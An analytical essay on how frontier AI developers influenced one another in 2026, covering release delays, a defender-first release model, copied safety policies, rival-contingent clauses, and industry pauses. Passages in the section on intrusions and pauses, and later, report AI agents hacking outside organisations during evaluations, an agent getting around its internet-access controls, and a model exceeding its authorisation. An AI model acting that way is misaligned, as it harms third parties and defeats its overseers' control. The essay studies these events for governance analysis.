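On 21 October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" through the delay. He was replying to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the post. He was counting from February, when Anthropic first had models of this class, to June. But a company needs time to test any model before release, and the version from 24 February was an early one. The general release of Fable 5 came only nine weeks after the announcement.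 Anthropic's caution therefore probably accounted for more than two months of the delay but less than the full four.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April. It had developed most of the model before Anthropic's announcement, so it was hardly responding to Mythos Preview. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 runs in April, and the institute reported the same result for GPT-5.5 in May. With so few runs, either model's true success rate could be between about 7% and 65%, so the tests suggest similar ability but don't establish that the two were equal. Epoch AI reports that sceptics also pointed to similar scores on several cyber benchmarks and to the absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5 launched.

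Amodei's claim about the lost lead is plausible. When Fable 5 came out in June, it scored about the same as GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's general capability index. If Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview in early April, the model would probably have been clearly ahead of any other public model for at least a couple of weeks. Anthropic would also have had two more months to sell it, if the company had enough computing power to serve new customers.

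But Anthropic gave up more of its lead in public products than in research. Its staff could use Mythos Preview from February and keep building the next model, so this would not count as a halt in the models of stopping described earlier. A developer that withholds a model may even gain some advantage in research, because its engineers can use a tool that rivals' engineers cannot.

GPT-5.5 did not necessarily undo the delay's protection, because it was a hosted model with its own safeguards. An open-weight model is a bigger problem. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. By then, Mythos Preview's first partners had been using it for at least six months.

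Amodei also wrote that Anthropic's strategy of raising standards by example works only if the company is at the frontier. This limits how long it can hold models back, because each delay reduces the lead that is supposed to draw other developers' attention.

### Whether OpenAI copied the restriction

Two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a product with advanced cyber abilities that it would give only to selected partners. Two days is too short to develop such a product in response to the announcement. According to iPress, OpenAI had also already introduced a pilot programme meant to give defenders these tools first.

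The pilot began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had published the relevant version of that framework in 2025. Both the framework and the pilot came before Mythos Preview, so if either company copied the idea of serving defenders first, it was more likely Anthropic, though no public document shows that it did.

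*The Oracle's Gambit* observes that the leading developers' frameworks specify when a model needs more safeguards or must stay private, but not how to time its release to different groups. So Anthropic's example could still have affected how many partners OpenAI chose or how long it made everyone else wait.

By summer the government was also applying pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its policy, and reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. By then OpenAI's own rules, the government's wishes and Anthropic's example all favoured restriction, so it is hard to tell from the September decision which mattered most. The February pilot is better evidence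 about Anthropic's influence, because Anthropic had not yet announced its restrictions.

Anthropic kept a whole model from the public that spring, but OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 widely and limited only the riskiest uses. In June, Anthropic moved towards the same arrangement, releasing Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to only a few. In October, it opened three levels of access with fewer blocked requests for security professionals who could show that they qualified. The two companies' practices became more alike over the year, and Anthropic's appear to have changed at least as much as OpenAI's did.

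### How long defenders should have a model first

*The Oracle's Gambit*, which appeared in July and was presented at a conference on game theory and security in October, tries to calculate how long a developer should wait before releasing a new model widely. The developer chooses a window of W weeks in which only defenders have the model.

During and after the window, defenders and attackers race over each flaw in a piece of software. Defenders must find the flaw, write a fix, test it and send it out. Attackers need only find the flaw and turn it into a working attack, and once a fix is out they can study it to learn what the flaw was. Each step has some probability κ of succeeding in a given week, which is higher with a better model, so it takes 1/κ weeks on average. The average time for the whole process is the sum of the average times for its steps.

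With the paper's estimates of κ, the averages for a single flaw are as follows, leaving aside attacks that start from a published fix.

| Who has which model | Defenders send out a fix | Attackers have a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defenders have Mythos Preview, attackers have Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

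If both sides get the new model at once, the attackers' lead grows from a week and a half to three weeks. If only defenders get it, they usually finish first. Users then take about nine more weeks to install the fix everywhere, so defenders need to keep exclusive access for some time after they finish.

The developer picks the window that maximises

defenders' welfare − c × W,

where c is the cost to the developer of each week's wait. The paper sets c at 0.05, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on one completely unprotected flaw. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to deal with at once, the best window is 24 weeks, or about 168 days. This reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release, from 0.34 to 0.27. Defenders' welfare rises by 3.48 and the wait costs 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, so the net gain is about 2.3.

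When there is only one flaw, the typical best window is 12 weeks. The researchers varied their estimates at random to allow for uncertainty, and giving defenders the model first remained the best choice for this step in 95% of cases.

The exact length of the window is less certain than the order of access. GPT-5.1, playing a panel of five security experts, estimated the weekly chances of success from test results. The researchers chose the penalty for waiting themselves because no public data could settle it. If it were more than about 0.145 a week, a 24-week window would be worse than immediate release, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile. The model also assumes that defenders can see exactly how far attackers have got and that attackers care only about doing damage.

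Two other assumptions matter more for rivalry. The developer in the model counts defenders' losses as its own, whereas a real company bears only part of them and would tend to choose a shorter window. The model also includes no other developers, as the researchers acknowledge. If a rival releases an equally capable AI model to the public without good safeguards after four weeks, attackers can use that one, and the remaining 20 weeks of waiting protect almost nobody. A developer that expected this would have little reason to plan for 24 weeks.

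Anthropic's window is hard to measure on this scale. The public had to wait nine weeks from the announcement, but Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep its most dangerous cyber abilities from attackers even after that. If those safeguards and OpenAI's worked, the window lasted until an open model came close to matching those abilities. A window of 168 days from 7 April would have ended on 22 September, only weeks before Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3, so defenders may have had about the length of time recommended in the model. However, every defender in the model gets the new AI, and Anthropic had given it to only about 200 organisations by the summer.

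### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government issued an export control order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

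The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested the technique and reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. This is the marginal-risk argument again, made by a company that wanted access to its model restored. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied it to every developer.

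Anthropic trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more requests that are harmless. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

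The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from a very large number of users almost immediately and bring it back with different safeguards. Anthropic's own rules also required it to keep customers' data for 30 days, so it could review how people had used Fable 5 before the shutdown.

Some effects of those three days remained. Customers kept what the model had written for them, including any answers a competitor might have collected for training. Anyone who had used it to find a flaw still knew about the flaw. Rivals had also seen that Anthropic could sell a model of this class to the public.

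The shutdown may have affected rivals more through the government than through the market. If the government can withdraw a competitor's model three days after launch, a developer has a reason to test its safeguards with officials first, or to accept a request to start with vetted partners. But the GPT-5.5 and Kimi models that could find the same flaws stayed available during the 18 days Fable 5 was offline, so customers who wanted a strong model could use a competitor's.

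## Safety policies copied between developers, and clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities under a policy it had published more than a year earlier. Most leading developers outside China now have such a policy. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls the contents of these policies "if-then commitments". Each developer promises that if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before going further.

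If developers copy each other's safety policies, caution can spread without anyone withholding a model. But some of these policies let a developer relax its precautions when a rival is careless, so one developer's carelessness could also spread to others.

### How the policies spread

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) introduced a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Google DeepMind (2024) followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with a policy, including xAI.

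The idea for these safety policies came from METR, which proposed it in 2023. In a later governance document, OpenAI credits METR, not Anthropic, with first proposing them. The order in which the policies appeared suggests that the other companies copied Anthropic, but several could have taken up METR's proposal without paying much attention to one another.

Governments were also setting deadlines. OpenAI had made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, and the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit that November. On 26 October, only five weeks after Anthropic's policy came out, OpenAI (2023) already described in a paper for the summit the framework it would publish in December.

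The next deadline came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a third summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Google DeepMind had published its first framework four days before the Seoul announcement. Meta published its own on 3 February 2025, and Google DeepMind released its second version a day later. On 7 February, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and said a revised framework would follow later that year. The deadline is enough to explain why these three announcements came in the same week, even if no company was reacting to another.

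The deadline did not work on everyone. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments but is not among METR's twelve.

The policies' contents are better evidence of imitation than their dates. OpenAI writes in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy. In another footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its own criteria for choosing which risks to track.

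Meta may in turn have borrowed from OpenAI. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the second version of the company's framework in April. That version requires "preparedness reports" and a "model spec", and OpenAI was already using "preparedness" and "Model Spec" in the names of its documents. The shared vocabulary is weak evidence of borrowing, though, because people move between these companies and bring their terms with them.

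Government deadlines probably explain much of the timing of these policies, while METR's proposal and copying between developers explain much of their form. A developer also risked little by adopting a rival's promises if it could revise them later. Karnofsky compares the early policies to a minimum viable product, which a company releases unfinished and then improves.

### What developers copied, and what they left out

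The policies share a basic design. Developers name dangerous capabilities, test for them, and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons.

Developers' safety policies differ in some ways. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through other policies. Google DeepMind did not follow, and still tests for "harmful manipulation" under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

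Promises to halt development spread less well than thresholds and tests. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In its first framework, Meta promised to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk.

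Google DeepMind's framework is weaker on this point. It requires adequate security for further development of a dangerous model, but requires safeguards against misuse only before external release.

Even the stronger promises did not bind a company as a contract would, because it could rewrite its own policy whatever its rivals did. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In May 2025, for example, it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, saying that the threats it was worried about at that level did not justify the protection. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

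OpenAI also decides when a halt under its clause can end, because it decides what counts as an adequate safeguard at the Critical level. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, described the safeguards the company would use for Astra, a model that had reached that level. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version without the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update so far. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

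Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

So Anthropic gave up the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do, not in response to any particular release. As in the coordination game described earlier, a developer's expectations about its rivals can be enough to change its policy.

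Anthropic now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of what other developers do from the steps it thinks the whole industry should take. It publishes goals and grades itself on them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. It says it remains free to pause and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

Six weeks later, Meta's second framework dropped the first one's promise to stop development but kept the promise to take the measures listed in a table. Meta might have felt freer to make this change after Anthropic dropped its pledge. But the new framework is stricter in other ways. It covers loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and requires reports on closed models as well as open ones.

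Anthropic's change did not immediately lead to a series of similar changes, and OpenAI did not follow within the next six months. When OpenAI assessed Astra in September, it still linked to its April 2025 framework, which included the halt clause. It had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the rewrite to Astra's abilities and the breach of Hugging Face.

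### The race to the top

From the beginning, Anthropic wanted other companies to copy its policy. Anthropic (2026) calls good risk governance "exportable" and hopes others can draw on its framework. Amodei calls the broader strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and pressure from recruits, customers and the media then pushes competitors to match it.

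Amodei's main evidence is the effect on rivals of hearing why recruits turned them down, and he writes that he asks new recruits to pass on their reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may mention the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead rivals about how much it matters. If 20 recruits turned down a rival and all mentioned a practice that only four cared about, the rival would overestimate its importance fivefold.

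Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good. The public gets better safeguards even if a rival adopts them because it wrongly believes they will help it recruit. But the rival may drop them once it notices that they make little difference.

Amodei names no practices or companies, but the reports that OpenAI adopted in 2025 are the clearest public example of the pattern he describes. Anthropic introduced its version in October 2024, and OpenAI introduced its own six months later. OpenAI acknowledged the parallel in a footnote, which contains no evidence that recruits were responsible.

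Amodei made a similar claim about public policy earlier in 2026, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that other developers had come to support positions Anthropic had advocated for years. But he also wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had made the dangers of AI undeniable. If so, his competitors may have changed their minds because of the danger rather than Anthropic's example.

The main argument against the strategy is that it encourages companies to compete on capabilities as well as safety. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise others' standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's pursuit of more capable AI leads its rivals to pursue it too, and that this is a bad trade if even the best safety standards are still inadequate.

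How bad the trade is depends on whether Anthropic needs to lead. Amodei writes in a footnote that the strategy still works if Anthropic is behind, though less powerfully. The spread of safety policies supports him. When Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within eight months. This is only one case, METR and two governments helped, and the policies were easy to adopt. A rival might need more persuading to copy something harder, such as a long delay.

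### Clauses that refer to rivals

Even before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, a footnote in its October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. OpenAI's staff had evidently read Anthropic's 2024 policy, since they credited it in a footnote, so the exception may have spread along with the reports.

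The current policies treat rivals in different ways:

| Developer | Trigger | Effect | Who decides | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight by a board committee | It must announce the change and share evidence that it is still more protective |
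| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its closest competitors have strong safeguards | Anthropic must delay development and release if necessary to contain the risk or match those competitors | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and release decisions | Regular risk reports, but the clause requires no separate notice |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards | Google DeepMind may judge that its own release adds little risk | Its internal governance bodies | The clause requires no notice |
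| Meta, April 2026 | Comparable models exist outside Meta | Meta uses them to anticipate risks and choose tests and safeguards | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | It publishes test results for the comparison models |

OpenAI's clause sets a strict rule but allows the company to loosen it if a rival is careless. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements. Under the conditions in OpenAI's announcement, the company must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, and the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

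But OpenAI's internal safety group can take rivals into account without using the clause. Whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. A rival's carelessness could influence that judgment without OpenAI announcing an adjustment, although the company promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions.

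Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to delay, but it takes on one duty if it is far ahead and another if its competitors are careful. Both duties apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Under a third, broader clause, if a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily a delay.

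These clauses don't cover a likely case, in which several companies are about equally advanced and one of them is careless about safety. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor evidence that all its competitors were safe, so its policy would not require it to delay, though it might still choose to.

Google DeepMind's clause makes the marginal-risk argument part of an ordinary release decision. The framework also lets the company treat the security of a model's weights as adequate if it matches that of similar models elsewhere. OpenAI has to remain more protective than the rival that triggered its clause, whereas Google DeepMind can accept equal protection. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

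Meta's comparison with other models does not directly allow weaker safeguards. Meta measures its main thresholds against a world without frontier AI, so a careless competitor should not change them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed standard like this could put a developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

No developer appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses. This is some evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, because its policy requires an announcement. It is much weaker evidence about Google DeepMind, which could treat a rival's model as one consideration among many without telling anyone. Anthropic's two duties to delay would apply only after it had built, or was about to build, a highly capable model, and it does not seem to have announced such a model.

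### How two clauses affect each other

Suppose that developers A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's, and that their safeguards can be scored from 0 to 10. Both start at 8. If B falls to 5, A may lower its own safeguards to 6, which is more protective than B's. B cannot use A's reduction to justify going lower, because A's safeguards are still stronger, so the reductions stop there.

Suppose neither has defected, but each underestimates the other's safeguards by 2 points. A sees B at 6 instead of 8 and lowers its score to 7. B sees A at 5 and drops to 6. A then sees B at 4 and drops to 5. Each believes it is still the more careful company, and the decline can continue until few safeguards remain.

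A developer can easily underestimate a rival's safeguards, since it knows all of its own but only some of the rival's. OpenAI's requirement to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are weak should make this mistake less likely, and an outside evaluator who had examined both companies could prevent it.

If each developer only has to match the other, as in Google DeepMind's security provision, the clauses keep them at the same level of safety but do not determine what that level is, so both can stay at 8 or at 3.

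Under clauses like Anthropic's, two developers, A and B, each promise to be careful if the other can show that it is careful. As long as both can show this, both must stay careful. If B stops, A's duty lapses, and if A then stops too, B has no duty to resume because A can no longer show that it is careful. Two developers who both start out careless could also remain that way, each waiting for proof from the other.

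The condition is harder to meet when there are more developers. Suppose A has four close competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of being careful. The chance that all four are careful is 66% (0.9^4). If each careful competitor also has only a 90% chance of being able to prove it, the chance that A will have the evidence it needs falls to 43% (0.81^4). A monitoring delay would make this worse, because the evidence might be out of date by the time A saw it.

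One careless company can therefore release all the others from their duty. This may be reasonable if that company would cause a disaster whatever the others did. But many harms add up across companies. If five companies are each likely to cause some cyberattacks, precautions by four of them still prevent most of those attacks, even if the fifth takes none.

### Promises made in person

Company leaders have also said publicly that their restraint depends on their rivals. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, appearing with Amodei, said that a somewhat slower pace of AI development would be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the pace would be mostly a matter between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out.

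These remarks show that both men saw the situation, at least between their own companies, as closer to a coordination game than a prisoner's dilemma. But neither said what the other would have to do, by when, or how anyone would check, so a rival could not rely on the remarks as it might on a written clause.

Amodei has made one promise that doesn't depend on rivals. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Competitors and the public cannot observe that belief. He also wrote that he considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, so the promise gives rivals little reason to expect a halt soon.

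### What the law now fixes

A law can require some precautions regardless of what competitors do. California's SB 53 was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, Mondaq reported in April 2026. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass both laws, as well as SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026. All three focus on transparency, and he now argues for binding rules that go further.

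The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show they comply. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

These laws have already changed what companies write. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework still describes its main approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

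As more developers write for the same regulators, similar policies become weaker evidence that one developer copied another. Developers may also start from the same text, since METR (2025) drafted an example framework based mainly on the European code and placed it in the public domain.

Regulation sets a firmer minimum for disclosure than for safeguards. California requires a developer to follow a safety framework that the developer writes itself. If the framework lets the company lower its safeguards when a rival is careless, the company can do so without violating it. The European code asks developers to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but leaves them considerable freedom to define "acceptable".

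A rival's carelessness could therefore still give OpenAI grounds to weaken its safeguards, but it would not excuse OpenAI from publishing its framework or reporting a serious incident in California.

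## Pauses and slowdowns: facial recognition in 2020, frontier models in 2026

The laws now in force leave the pace of AI development to the companies. Even so, some companies have held back at about the same time, first over facial recognition in June 2020 and then over frontier models in the second half of 2026. Enough time has passed since 2020 to see what became of the promises made then.

### Three promises in four days

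A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, on 25 May 2020, and protests against police violence spread across the United States. Two weeks later, three large companies limited their facial recognition software.

- On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software.
- On 10 June, Amazon barred the police from using its product, Rekognition, for one year. Groups that search for missing and trafficked children could still use it.
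- On 11 June, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

The protests are an obvious common cause of the three companies' decisions, and they explain why Amazon and Microsoft singled out the police. But Amazon had defended selling Rekognition to the police for two years, against civil rights groups and some of its own shareholders, and it gave way two days after IBM's letter. A company can write a promise much faster than it can develop a new model, so the short gap doesn't rule out IBM's influence. None of the three companies credited another, and their terms differed. The protests probably changed the companies' decisions, though IBM may have affected when the other two announced theirs.

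The companies also gave up little revenue by making these promises. IBM reportedly earned little from facial recognition, and Microsoft said it had no US police departments as customers. NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which were already supplying the police, continued to do so. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned at the time that if every responsible company left this market, less responsible ones would have it to themselves.

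The companies' limits lasted for years but were narrow. Amazon extended its ban in 2021 until further notice. Microsoft added a similar ban to the terms of its Azure OpenAI service in 2024, when Congress had still not passed the law Microsoft was waiting for. But IBM agreed in 2023 to build a biometrics system for the British government that included face matching, and said this was not the general-purpose software it had given up. In early 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's Rekognition to analyse images and video, though the disclosure did not mention matching faces.

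### Intrusions and short pauses, July to early September 2026

Slowing frontier model development costs far more than giving up a small line of business. The first pauses of 2026 followed accidents.

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, had broken into Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August, Meta disclosed an intrusion by its Muse model. Google said on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

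One company's disclosure may have prompted the next. Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI's, having searched its old records, as a company might after reading about a rival's accident. But Google disclosed its intrusions only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks. The pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* adds that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted.

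Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its own intrusions had happened during cyber evaluations, so it had reason to halt them without OpenAI's example. Both companies mostly paused the kind of work that had gone wrong, and neither made its pause conditional on what rivals did.

### Amodei's call to slow down

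In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) turned these separate pauses into a proposal for the industry. The title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of frontier developers. If staff were pressing several companies at once, that pressure would be another common cause of what their leaders said next.

Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. If a slowdown gave researchers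 an extra year or two, he argued, they could use it to make such failures much less likely.

He proposed three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

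Altman publicly agreed with Amodei almost immediately and promised to match the first step. Musk, who runs xAI, also expressed support. Zuckerberg did not, and ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model on its own initiative over safety and security concerns.

Altman's promise is the clearest case of influence in these months. He named Amodei, responded within days, and adopted a specific measure that Amodei had just proposed. OpenAI's own accident gave it a reason to want outside scrutiny, but does not explain why it chose this form of scrutiny that week.

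### Why the developers cannot simply agree

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to reduce output without weighing its benefits, and a joint limit on training new models could look like such an agreement.

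A safety motive might not be a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that competitors cannot justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

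Even a public offer to slow down if a rival does the same carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case accusing Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to stop competing on price.

The law still lets a developer slow down alone, even if it expects others to follow. Developers can also jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all, and they can usually set technical standards together if the process is fair. This may be partly why leaders have published separate essays and asked for legislation instead of announcing a joint pause.

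Antitrust law also makes influence harder to detect. A company that slowed down because a rival did would be wise not to say so, since a regulator might take it as a sign of an agreement. The absence of any mention of Anthropic in OpenAI's November essay is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was not responding to Anthropic.

### OpenAI stops again while launches continue

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around controls on its internet access during a training run. OpenAI then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in new safeguards. On 28 September it emerged that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

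Both decisions had causes inside OpenAI. The company had also reacted in much the same way in August, a month before Amodei's essay, so the essay was probably not necessary for the September pause, though it may have made the pause easier to announce. Altman had just told the public that the industry should slow down, and carrying on after another escape would have looked bad.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. Reuters had reported that month that Anthropic was considering a launch to counter Astra, but it is not clear that Opus 5.5 was the model under consideration. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

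These launches do not strictly contradict the September essay, because Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders check them. He said it did not mean halting training. But this definition is so loose that a developer can endorse pacing and still release models as often as before.

### Are the evaluators in place?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work at the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

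Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a removal, without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* mentions that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced a team of its own. Days before METR's access became public, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic later became more flexible. The terms of METR's access are now published, so a rival that wants to match Anthropic's promise can compare them with its own.

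On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's example was then no longer the only pressure on the other companies, so if Google or Meta lets evaluators in next year, it could be following Anthropic or keeping that pledge.

The system also has limits. The companies choose their own evaluators, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. Large banks, he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, have whole teams of resident examiners. But even a few insiders can correct one weakness in Anthropic's own reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still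 the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a report that METR published on 5 November, drawing on a review that began in August. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers must take much of this on trust.

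### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, when a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment before it started. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

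Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that the company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues and paused the general release of new frontier models. That pause must have been recent, since Fable 5.2 had come out only three weeks earlier.

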